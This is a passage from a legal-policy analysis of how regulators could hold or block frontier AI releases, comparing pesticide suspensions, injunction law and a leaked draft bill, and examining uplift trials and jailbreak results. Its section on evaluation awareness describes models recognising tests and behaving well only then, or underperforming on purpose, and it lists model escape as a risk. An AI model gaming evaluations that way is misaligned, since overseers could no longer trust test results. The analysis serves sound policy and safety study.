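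The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had interpreted the phrase before Congress added that definition. The EPA had begun cancellation proceedings for the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin but refused an environmental group's request to suspend them. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the court sent the refusal back for reconsideration and cautioned against limiting an imminent hazard to "a concept of crisis". A "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the full proceeding would take was enough.

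The EPA suspended most uses of the insecticides in 1974, and the same court upheld most of its decision the following year. The agency relied on tumours in laboratory animals and on residues in the body fat of almost everyone it had tested. Nobody had traced a particular person's cancer to the insecticides, and any cancers might take decades to appear. The court still let the EPA count another year of exposure as a hazard. On this reading, publishing a model's weights could also be an imminent hazard, even if an attack is a year away.

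The manufacturer normally gets a fast hearing before a suspension takes effect. In an emergency the EPA can suspend first, but the order expires after 90 days unless the agency starts cancellation. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge in Michigan defined an emergency as a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. This definition kept the likelihood required in 1972 but shortened the period.

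Dow went to court after the EPA suspended several uses of its weedkiller 2,4,5-T, largely because a study had linked forest spraying in Oregon with miscarriages. The judge wrote that he would not have ordered the suspension himself, but he upheld it because it was not arbitrary. Other scientists soon found serious faults in the study, yet the suspended uses never resumed. The EPA may still have been right, since 2,4,5-T contained a toxic dioxin. Supporters of a high threshold can fairly complain that a temporary order based on a weak study became permanent, and that the judge let it stand out of deference to the agency.

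### The DCPA suspension

After using the emergency power in the 1980s, the EPA did not use it again for almost 40 years. On 6 August 2024 it suspended every product containing DCPA, also called Dacthal, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. DCPA can change thyroid hormone levels in a fetus, and doctors link such changes to low birth weight and impaired brain development. The EPA estimated that pregnant workers handling DCPA could receive 4 to 20 times the exposure it considered safe for their unborn babies. Under the label instructions, workers had to stay out of a treated field for 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the field could remain unsafe for 25 days or more.

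The agency acted without waiting for doctors to identify children whom DCPA had injured. It combined a study of the chemical's effect on the thyroid with estimates of how much reached farmworkers, and concluded that the ordinary procedure would take too long. Officials can therefore meet a threshold of likely serious harm before anyone falls ill, provided they know how the product does harm and how many people it will reach.

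The weakness of relying on such a threshold is that a regulator may need the company's data to show the hazard, as the EPA did before the order. In January 2013 the EPA required the manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies, including the thyroid study, which was due in January 2016. AMVAC submitted that study in August 2022, more than six years late, and farmworkers handled DCPA throughout that period.

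The EPA could also suspend a pesticide for missing data, without showing that it was dangerous, but it waited until April 2022 to give notice that it would use this power. It suspended DCPA on that ground in August 2023 and lifted the suspension in November, after AMVAC had supplied enough of the missing studies. The emergency order followed nine months later. Much of the delay was thus the EPA's fault for tolerating missed deadlines. A law that requires the government to prove likely harm before it acts needs a penalty for withholding evidence and an agency willing to impose it.

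### Anthropic's draft bill

The most detailed proposal for a high threshold in AI comes from Anthropic, which had lost access to its own customers in June. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text was last edited on 29 September, had no sponsor, and left several penalties and time limits blank.

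The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would also have to come from one of three sources:

- a biological weapon;
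- a cyberattack;
- a model escaping its developer's control.

The casualty and damage figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters that developers must plan for and report on. A lower figure there would only mean more planning, which takes some staff time. Anthropic's draft instead uses the figures as a condition for blocking a model, so the government could not act against anything smaller. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would apparently be no problem. Any numerical limit is open to that objection. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is more informative, because the House bill uses the same figures and also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

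The proposals differ more in who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order directly. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, and the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

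According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would settle every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

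Review "without deference" reverses the approach the courts took to Vanda's stomach drug and Dow's weedkiller. Under that standard, a judge who doubted the miscarriage study could have refused to stop 2,4,5-T. But in an AI case, the judge would also have to decide for herself whether success at a laboratory task predicts success with a weapon, which specialists dispute. She could appoint an expert to advise her, though that takes time. If she remained unsure, the government would lose, because it would carry the burden of proof.

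Anthropic's lawyers had milder options when they wrote the draft. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June listed several ways to block dangerous models, which lawmakers could choose from and combine. Under one, an agency could stop a developer from deploying further models if an evaluator found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place, or had not had enough time or access for a proper evaluation. The framework offered court enforcement as an optional safeguard and added that in imminent cases a restriction could take effect first and lapse if a court did not uphold it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. That is true of the court's role, but the draft required imminence for any blocking order, while the framework mentioned it only as a reason to act faster.

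### What courts ordinarily require

Courts already have a test for stopping an activity before a full trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had granted a preliminary injunction because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court ruled that this standard was too lenient. Someone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

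The Court added that the Navy would have won even if the groups had shown likely harm to the animals, because the public interest in trained sailors outweighed that harm. A judge using this test for Model M would have to consider both the engineers who need the model and the people it might endanger.

Government agencies do not automatically get an easier test. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the federal labour board sought an injunction reinstating seven dismissed workers while their case continued. Lower courts had required it to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that the company had broken the law. The Supreme Court told them to apply the four-part *Winter* test because Congress had not clearly directed otherwise. If an AI statute requires the government to go to court but doesn't specify a test, a judge will probably apply *Winter*.

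| Test | What the decision-maker must find | Who can stop the product first | How the product's benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide suspension | Unreasonable harm is likely while cancellation proceeds | The EPA, after a fast hearing if the maker asks for one | As part of deciding whether the harm is unreasonable |
| Emergency pesticide suspension | Serious harm is substantially likely before a suspension hearing could finish | The EPA, with a hearing afterwards | As one factor |
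| Preliminary injunction under *Winter* | Irreparable harm and victory at trial are both likely | A judge | In balancing hardships and the public interest |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster from one of three sources | A judge, on the Commerce Department's petition | As harm that a blocking order would cause |

The draft's threshold could be easier to meet than the one in *Winter*, because it refers to a risk of disaster. If the judge used the ordinary civil standard, she would have to be more than half sure that release created a foreseeable and imminent risk, but she would not have to think the disaster itself was likely. A 1 in 50 chance of a deadly epidemic is a risk on any normal reading, even though the epidemic is unlikely.

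A judge might also read "imminent" the way the D.C. Circuit read it for pesticides, especially since that court hears appeals from the district court named in Anthropic's draft. Under that reading, a pesticide hazard is imminent if it will do harm before the EPA can finish cancellation, the ordinary procedure, which doesn't require imminence. The comparison is imperfect because the draft allows blocking only for imminent risks, so the government has no slower procedure for a serious risk that is further away.

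### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The draft angered people who usually side with Anthropic, including Nathan Calvin of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, who said it made him "viscerally angry". According to Hashim, Calvin objected that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not require her to consider the harm from leaving it available. A judge who has just found an imminent risk of mass death is unlikely to forget that risk. But a model that threatens 60 people and one that threatens 60,000 both meet the threshold, and the draft tells her to consider only the harm an order would cause. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that copies the balancing test from *Winter*.

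Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, since it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Other federal agencies would be excluded too, so only the Commerce Department could sue for a suspension on those grounds, and a future secretary who thought AI dangers were exaggerated could choose not to.

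The quality of the evidence is another concern. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that the evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet set standards, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, criticised the draft for overriding state safety laws without creating a federal system that could evolve. Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, and praised its security provisions and its treatment of containment failures and of AI that automates AI research.

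Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but he agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He defended "a meaningful standard" for the courts but did not say how sure a judge should be. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds and promised new wording on state laws, but he offered only further dialogue on the court's role.

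Cimino compared the draft with emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals. The comparison is accurate on procedure. If a federal inspector finds workers in a trench that is about to collapse, the Labor Department must ask a district court to close the site, though the court can close it without notice for up to five days. The EPA must also sue over an imminently hazardous chemical.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks these are the wrong models to follow because mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He wants the government to take an AI model down first and argue about it afterwards, through a formal process that the developer could quickly challenge in court. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

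Pesticide law suggests that his position and the case for a high threshold are compatible. The EPA must show that serious harm is likely, but in an emergency it can suspend a product on its own authority, and the manufacturer can immediately challenge the suspension in district court. An AI law could keep Anthropic's demanding threshold while letting the Commerce Department block a release for a few days before a judge rules. The developer would lose those few days if the department turned out to be wrong, but it could not publish the weights while the department's lawyers were still writing their petition.

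Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that no other agency may suspend a model, unless officials treat a ban on foreign users as something other than a suspension. They probably could, since the June directive formally restricted only foreign nationals' access, although everyone lost access to the models. A high threshold in one statute would not have protected the company from that directive.

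### The Senate negotiations

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, have been working on a bill that would put the court in a different position. Stan, citing Reuters, reported in mid-September that the bill would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let the developer then challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and had published no text.

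Who must go to court first matters a great deal, because a model can lose its value within months. If the government must win before it can block a model, the developer can sell the model during the case. If the developer must sue, the model stays off the market until a judge lifts the order, which a deferential judge may never do. A threshold of "likely severe harm" would therefore give a developer less protection in the Senate plan than in Anthropic's, unless the bill also required the judge to examine the evidence afresh.

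Semafor described the senators' bill as the only viable option before 2027, and reported that AI developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close...* later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic, including over enforcement, had put the agreement on hold. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That objection is consistent with Anthropic's own draft, which would require the department to argue for a suspension of limited length.

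Meanwhile, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Because members of the same committee have made rival proposals, the senators probably still have more to settle than the threshold for blocking a model.

### Small chances of very large disasters

The most serious problem with requiring likely harm is that the worst AI disasters may be unlikely for any single model. Suppose specialists agree that releasing a model creates a 1 in 100 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths would be 10,000. A government that could act only against probable disasters would have to allow the release, but it could stop a model that was 60 per cent likely to kill 51 people.

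Some courts have required a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol and reasoned that a less likely harm can still endanger public health if it is more severe. The judge in Dow's case likewise treated the seriousness of the harm, its probability and its immediacy as separate factors to consider together.

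Supporters of a high threshold point out that nobody can calculate a 1 in 100 chance of an AI-assisted epidemic the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. If small probabilities are enough, an official can justify blocking almost any model by imagining a terrible enough disaster, and the threshold no longer restrains officials. The developer would have to prove that the chance was even smaller, which may be impossible.

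A workable compromise would lower the required probability for larger disasters but require specific evidence of how the model would contribute to one. To block a model over the risk of an epidemic, for example, testers would have to show which difficult steps it helps people complete and why those people could manage the remaining steps. This standard would be less predictable than a fixed threshold, but it would still stop an official from blocking a model because of its general capability or out of dislike for its maker.

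### Model M under both tests

Suppose a full review of Model M would take six months. Under the pesticide test, officials would have to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm if people could use the model during those months. The laboratory trial and the jailbreaks suggest a danger, but they don't show how likely it is to hurt anyone in that time. For DCPA, the EPA could estimate the dose that reached a worker and compare it with a safe dose. Officials reviewing Model M have no similar estimate of how many users would try to make a weapon, or how many of those could obtain the materials and finish it.

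Officials would have a better case against publishing the weights, because nobody could reverse publication after six months. They would still need specialists to link the harmless task to a real weapon. The EPA's power to suspend a product for missing data would not help them with the unfinished cyber test, because the government's own testers are late.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have three days to prepare a petition. A biological weapon is one of the listed sources of harm, but the developer would argue, before a judge who owed the department no deference, that 60 people's attempts at a harmless task do not establish an imminent risk of mass death. The judge would also have to consider the customers waiting for the model. On the present evidence she would probably deny the petition, and the developer could release Model M to the public on day 30.

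If the cyber test later shows that the model can break into hospital networks without human help, the department can return to court, because the draft also covers models already in use. The court could then order the developer to cut off access through its own servers. That order would be much less effective if the developer had published the weights on day 30.

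## What pre-release tests can prove

If a judge let Model M's release go ahead for lack of evidence, the testers could come back with results from a larger test. But perhaps no test of an unreleased model, however careful, can show that severe harm is likely. If so, a law that required such proof would almost never stop a release because of a test result. If tests can't rule out the danger either, a law that held every model with an unresolved danger would hold nearly all of the most capable ones.

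### From a test score to a disaster

For Model M to contribute to a deadly epidemic, it would have to be capable of giving the relevant advice, and that advice would have to let someone do what they otherwise couldn't. That person would have to get past the safeguards and want to kill people badly enough to keep working at it, and the attempt would have to succeed. Pre-release tests measure the earlier conditions much better than the later ones.

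| Link | Evidence from Model M's tests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Indirect: people did better at one laboratory task with the model | Whether the model knows the harder steps in making a weapon |
| Real help to a user | 47 per cent finished the task with the model, 27 per cent without it | Whether the gap is real, and whether it carries over to hazardous work |
| Safeguards | 4 of 200 attempts to get past them succeeded | How a patient attacker would fare |
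| Someone willing to misuse it | None | How many people would try, and whether they could get the materials |
| Harm | None | Whether an attempt would work, and how many people it would hurt |

The jailbreak result is hard to interpret. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries. But the four successes may all have used one technique, which the developer could block in a day or an attacker could reuse every time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concentrates on "universal jailbreaks", which reliably get past a system's safeguards, because the company thinks a model would contribute to a weapon mostly through repeated help over a long period. The testers should therefore report how long each technique kept working as well as how many attempts succeeded.

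Some invented numbers show how the chain affects a legal finding. Suppose officials are 95 per cent sure that Model M helps people with the laboratory task. They see a 50 per cent chance that this help carries over to a weapon, and a 50 per cent chance that a determined user gets past the safeguards. They also see a 10 per cent chance that someone with the materials makes a serious attempt in the year after release, and a 10 per cent chance that such an attempt kills many people. If each figure assumes that the earlier links hold, the chance of a disaster is the product of all five, or about 1 in 420.

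If a perfect trial then raised the first figure from 95 to 100 per cent, the answer would become 1 in 400. The trial would remove all doubt about the task but hardly change the estimated risk. An intelligence report that a terrorist group was recruiting biologists could change it far more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that governments have information about such groups' plans and intentions that developers lack. That is a good reason to involve the government in the decision, though a developer will find it hard to answer evidence that officials won't let it see.

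Given these numbers, officials could not honestly tell a court that a disaster was likely, or that there was the "substantial likelihood" of one that pesticide law requires. They might still show a "foreseeable and material risk", the FRONTIER Act's phrase, because a 1 in 400 chance of mass deaths is serious. Tests can therefore help a good deal to prove a risk, but for biological weapons they can't prove likely harm without other evidence.

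The later links are less doubtful for cyberattacks, because plenty of criminals already attack computer networks and they don't need a laboratory. Models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53. If Model M's unfinished test showed that the model could break into well-defended hospital networks without human help, officials could make a much stronger case that serious harm was likely.

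Even then, the safeguards would matter. In November 2026, OpenAI decided that its models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It released both with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A regulator who looked only at capability would have blocked both releases.

### The statistics of Model M

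The laboratory trial leaves some doubt even about the link it measures. The gap between the two groups is 20 percentage points, but with only 30 people in each group, chance could account for much of it. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard way of expressing that uncertainty, runs from about −4 to +44 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, between 11 and 18 per cent of the time, depending on which standard test is used. Scientists conventionally want that figure to be below 5 per cent.

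A statistician can also directly calculate the probability that the model helps, but she needs a prior, which describes what she believed before the trial. With a flat prior, which treats every possible success rate as equally plausible, the results make it about 95 per cent likely that Model M has some real benefit.

These two answers come from the same data and do not conflict. On a flat prior, a result like this passes the usual significance test only when the statistician is about 97.5 per cent sure that the effect runs in the direction the trial found. Model M's trial falls just short, at 95 per cent, but that is far more than a civil court needs and more than enough for "clear and convincing" evidence. A scientist could therefore correctly report "no significant difference" while a judge correctly found that the model probably helps.

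Scientists have good reasons for their stricter rule, since a false result in a journal can mislead other researchers for years and they can usually collect more data before publishing. A regulator on day 27 has only until day 30 to decide, and the hold lapses if the regulator does nothing. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors accused the manufacturer of a cold remedy of concealing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company objected that the reports did not reach statistical significance. The US Supreme Court refused to make that a requirement, pointing out that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant. The case concerned what investors would want to know, but it would make it hard for Model M's developer to argue that a failed significance test settles the question.

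One of the developer's better arguments against the 95 per cent figure would be that a flat prior gives too much weight to large effects. Suppose a sceptic thought before the trial that the model probably made little difference, with only about a 5 per cent chance of an effect larger than 20 points in either direction. After seeing the results, she would be about 85 per cent sure of some benefit, and her best estimate of its size would be 8 points instead of 20.

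The developer could also ask how many tests the government ran. If testers try 20 unrelated tasks with a model that helps with none of them, they should expect one result about this striking by chance. A statute can address this by requiring testers to name their tests in advance and report every result.

The 95 per cent also includes benefits too small to matter. On the same flat prior, the probability that Model M raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points is a little under 80 per cent, and the probability that it does so by more than 30 is roughly 20 per cent. A hold statute that required only that a model "provides assistance" would be easy to satisfy. If it required substantial assistance, the decision-maker would have to decide how many points count as substantial before applying these probabilities.

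A larger trial would reduce this uncertainty. Even if the model's true effect were 20 points, a trial with 30 people per group would reach statistical significance less than 40 per cent of the time. With about 90 people per group, that would rise to 80 per cent. Extending a hold to run the larger trial is sensible, as long as officials remember that it strengthens only one link in the chain of evidence.

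### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps people with little biology training, with very different results. Both used models from mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they are more useful for learning how to measure this kind of help than for judging what today's models can do.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that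 the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

About 90 per cent of the study's participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to both legitimate and harmful uses. This finding is self-reported, and getting answers to test questions is easier than getting a model's help with an entire weapons project. Still, it does not support a developer's decision to rely mainly on refusals as a safeguard.

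*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

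Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), but that gap also narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and chemicals.

Yet the results of Hong and colleagues, like those of Model M's testers, lead to different conclusions under different standards. The AI group did at least slightly better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A further statistical analysis estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. For a typical task of this kind, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter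 to a 2.6-fold increase. A court that applied "more likely than not" could find that the models helped, although the trial's main result showed no benefit.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would finish the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A government tester who relied on the headline result would conclude that the models were harmless, but the trial was too small to show that.

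A high score on a computer-based test is therefore weak evidence that a model helps people in a laboratory. Better models in one study can't explain the difference between the computer and laboratory results, since both studies used much the same models. Hong and colleagues suggest that some practical skills may be hard to learn from text, and that novices may not know enough to spot bad advice. Opponents of a hold can fairly cite the laboratory results against a regulator who has only written tests. Model M's trial is better evidence than written tests because people performed a physical task.

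The same results can't reassure a regulator about a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because newer tools may give better advice and people are learning to use them. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

Some developers now test whether a model could do the laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out a simulated experiment with three harmless organisms. If automated laboratories become easy to hire, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will matter less, and trials such as Hong and colleagues' will measure only part of the danger.

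### Claude Opus 4 and the danger Anthropic couldn't rule out

Anthropic had to make a decision based on similar evidence in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that the policy also required these protections if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that capability threshold.

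Anthropic's system card for the model distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, usually by showing that it fails at something easier. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the capability, so it must be harder and more realistic, and it typically involves human participants. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests.

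In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that one of fivefold or more would create significant additional risk.

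Claude Opus 4 was therefore under the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. The margins of error support that judgement. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so if both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the improvement could have been as small as 1.3-fold or as large as 6.3-fold. Other results were also mixed. The model scored above Anthropic's threshold for ruling a danger in on one long virology task, and between the thresholds for ruling it out and ruling it in on another. Every participant's plan in the weapons trial still contained critical failures.

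Anthropic released the model with the stronger protections while still investigating whether they were necessary, and said it might remove them later. In its report on the decision, Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds of concern.

Supporters of a strict hold can point out that Anthropic did not get a clear answer about the danger of Claude Opus 4 in time for its release, despite having full access to the model and strong commercial reasons to want one. A rule blocking any model whose danger the developer could not rule out would have kept it off the market. But the evidence also fell far short of showing that anyone was likely to be hurt, and Anthropic responded by strengthening the safeguards. The episode supports using "cannot be ruled out" as a reason for conditions on a release much more strongly than as a reason for a prohibition.

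Government testers may have even less evidence for other models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had a controlled trial of this kind.

### When models pass every test

A rule-out test works only if the model fails it. Once a model passes, testers know it is at least that capable, but not how much more it can do. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had rapidly become too easy, and that models outscored human experts on many of them.

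Tests of software skills have the same problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was high because METR had few tasks left that were too hard for the model. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

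METR then added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Work that needs judgement is especially hard to test because there may be no agreed right answer to compare with a model's. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So testers can still find weaknesses, but they need expensive methods.

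Testers can run a multiple-choice test in an afternoon, but Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. That is too long for Model M's 30 days or the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. If quick tests can no longer rule out a danger, a strict rule will hold more models, and for longer, even if the models are no more dangerous. Congress would have to either pay for trials that start on earlier versions before a model is finished or accept that many holds will end without an answer.

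### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz, relaying highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), writes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. For example, a model may mention in its written reasoning that it could be in a test. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without writing anything that would reveal it.

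A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises the test. Recognition doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything, since it may behave exactly as it would have anyway. Suppose officials think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and use a test that safe models always pass and dangerous ones pass only 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 9 per cent. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass 55 per cent of the time, and a pass will reduce the chance of danger only to about 35 per cent.

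A bad result is usually more reliable evidence than a good one. A model can perform below its ability in a test, but it can't break into a test network without the skill to do so. Bad results from tests of behaviour are less clear, because a model may treat the scenario as fictional and do something it would not do with real users.

For Model M, test awareness would matter mainly as a reason to doubt reassuring results. If the model recognised the testers' attacks on its safeguards, it may have refused more often than it would with ordinary users, and the true success rate of such attacks may be above 2 per cent. Testers can check by disguising the same requests as ordinary traffic and comparing the refusal rates. Without that comparison, signs of awareness justify less confidence in a pass, but they are not evidence of a particular danger. A statute that treated them as a ground for a hold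 would probably apply to most of the leading models.

### Checking test findings against later misuse

The best way to find out what pre-release tests can prove is to compare their results with how people later used the models. Researchers would collect the test results for every frontier model released over several years, including those that developers kept private, and count the serious attempts to misuse each model after its release. They could then see whether models with worrying results had more such attempts.

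Counting only catastrophes would not be enough, because even if 30 models reached the market without causing one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10 per model. The study would have to count less severe events, such as computer intrusions that investigators trace to a model, or accounts that developers close because someone was seeking help with a weapon. SB 53's incident reports could supply some of this information. Ziosi describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, at a time when governments risk acting either too early or too late.

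Safeguards would complicate the comparison between test results and later misuse. Anthropic strengthened its protections after Claude Opus 4's worrying results, so a lack of misuse afterwards might mean that the results were a false alarm or that the protections worked. Researchers would need to compare models with similar results but different safeguards. Models with published weights would be especially useful because users can remove their protections, but developers know much less about who uses them and for what.

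Developers can start forecasting a model's own misbehaviour before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's use on the company's internal coding work. Comparing such forecasts with the model's later behaviour in real use would show how reliable they are.

Researchers also need to study directly how performance on harmless tasks relates to performance on dangerous ones. They could have the same people attempt several harmless tasks of increasing difficulty and see whether success at the easy ones predicts success at the hard ones. They couldn't ethically include building a real weapon, so specialists would still have to judge whether the results predict success at that.

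If models with findings like Model M's turned out to be involved in serious misuse ten times as often as other models, officials could present a defensible numerical estimate for the later links at a hearing. The laboratory result would be a poor reason for even a short extension if such models were involved no more often than others.

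## Who bears the burden of proof

Until researchers compare test findings with later misuse, officials reviewing a model like Model M will often finish their tests unsure whether it is dangerous. Supporters of a strict hold think the developer should lose in that case, because it wants to expose other people to the risk. Supporters of a high threshold think the government should lose, because it wants to stop a company from selling its product. The two groups could agree on how much danger justifies a hold and still disagree about Model M, because they put the burden of proof on different sides.

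### The federal default

The default rule in American law comes from section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), which says that "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. The Supreme Court interpreted this provision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. A Labor Department judge found the evidence equally strong on both sides and ruled for him under the department's "true doubt" rule, which decided such cases in the claimant's favor.

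The Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. It held that "burden of proof" in the Act means the burden of persuading the decision-maker, so the party asking for an order loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An agency can't shift the burden in a way that conflicts with the Act, but Congress can.

An agency that asks for an order extending the hold on Model M would therefore have to prove its case. But whether the agency has to ask depends on how Congress drafts the hold. If the hold lapses on day 30 unless the agency obtains an order, the agency is the proponent. If the developer may not release the model until the agency approves it, the developer is an applicant. In nuclear licensing, for example, the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* normally puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order". Unless the bills provide otherwise, a developer would probably carry the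 burden under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, and the Commerce Secretary would probably carry it under the SAFE draft, which lets the Secretary block a model.

Even an applicant has some protection. According to the committee reports on the 1946 Act, once an applicant has made out a case with credible evidence, the agency must answer with evidence of its own and may not "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve" it.

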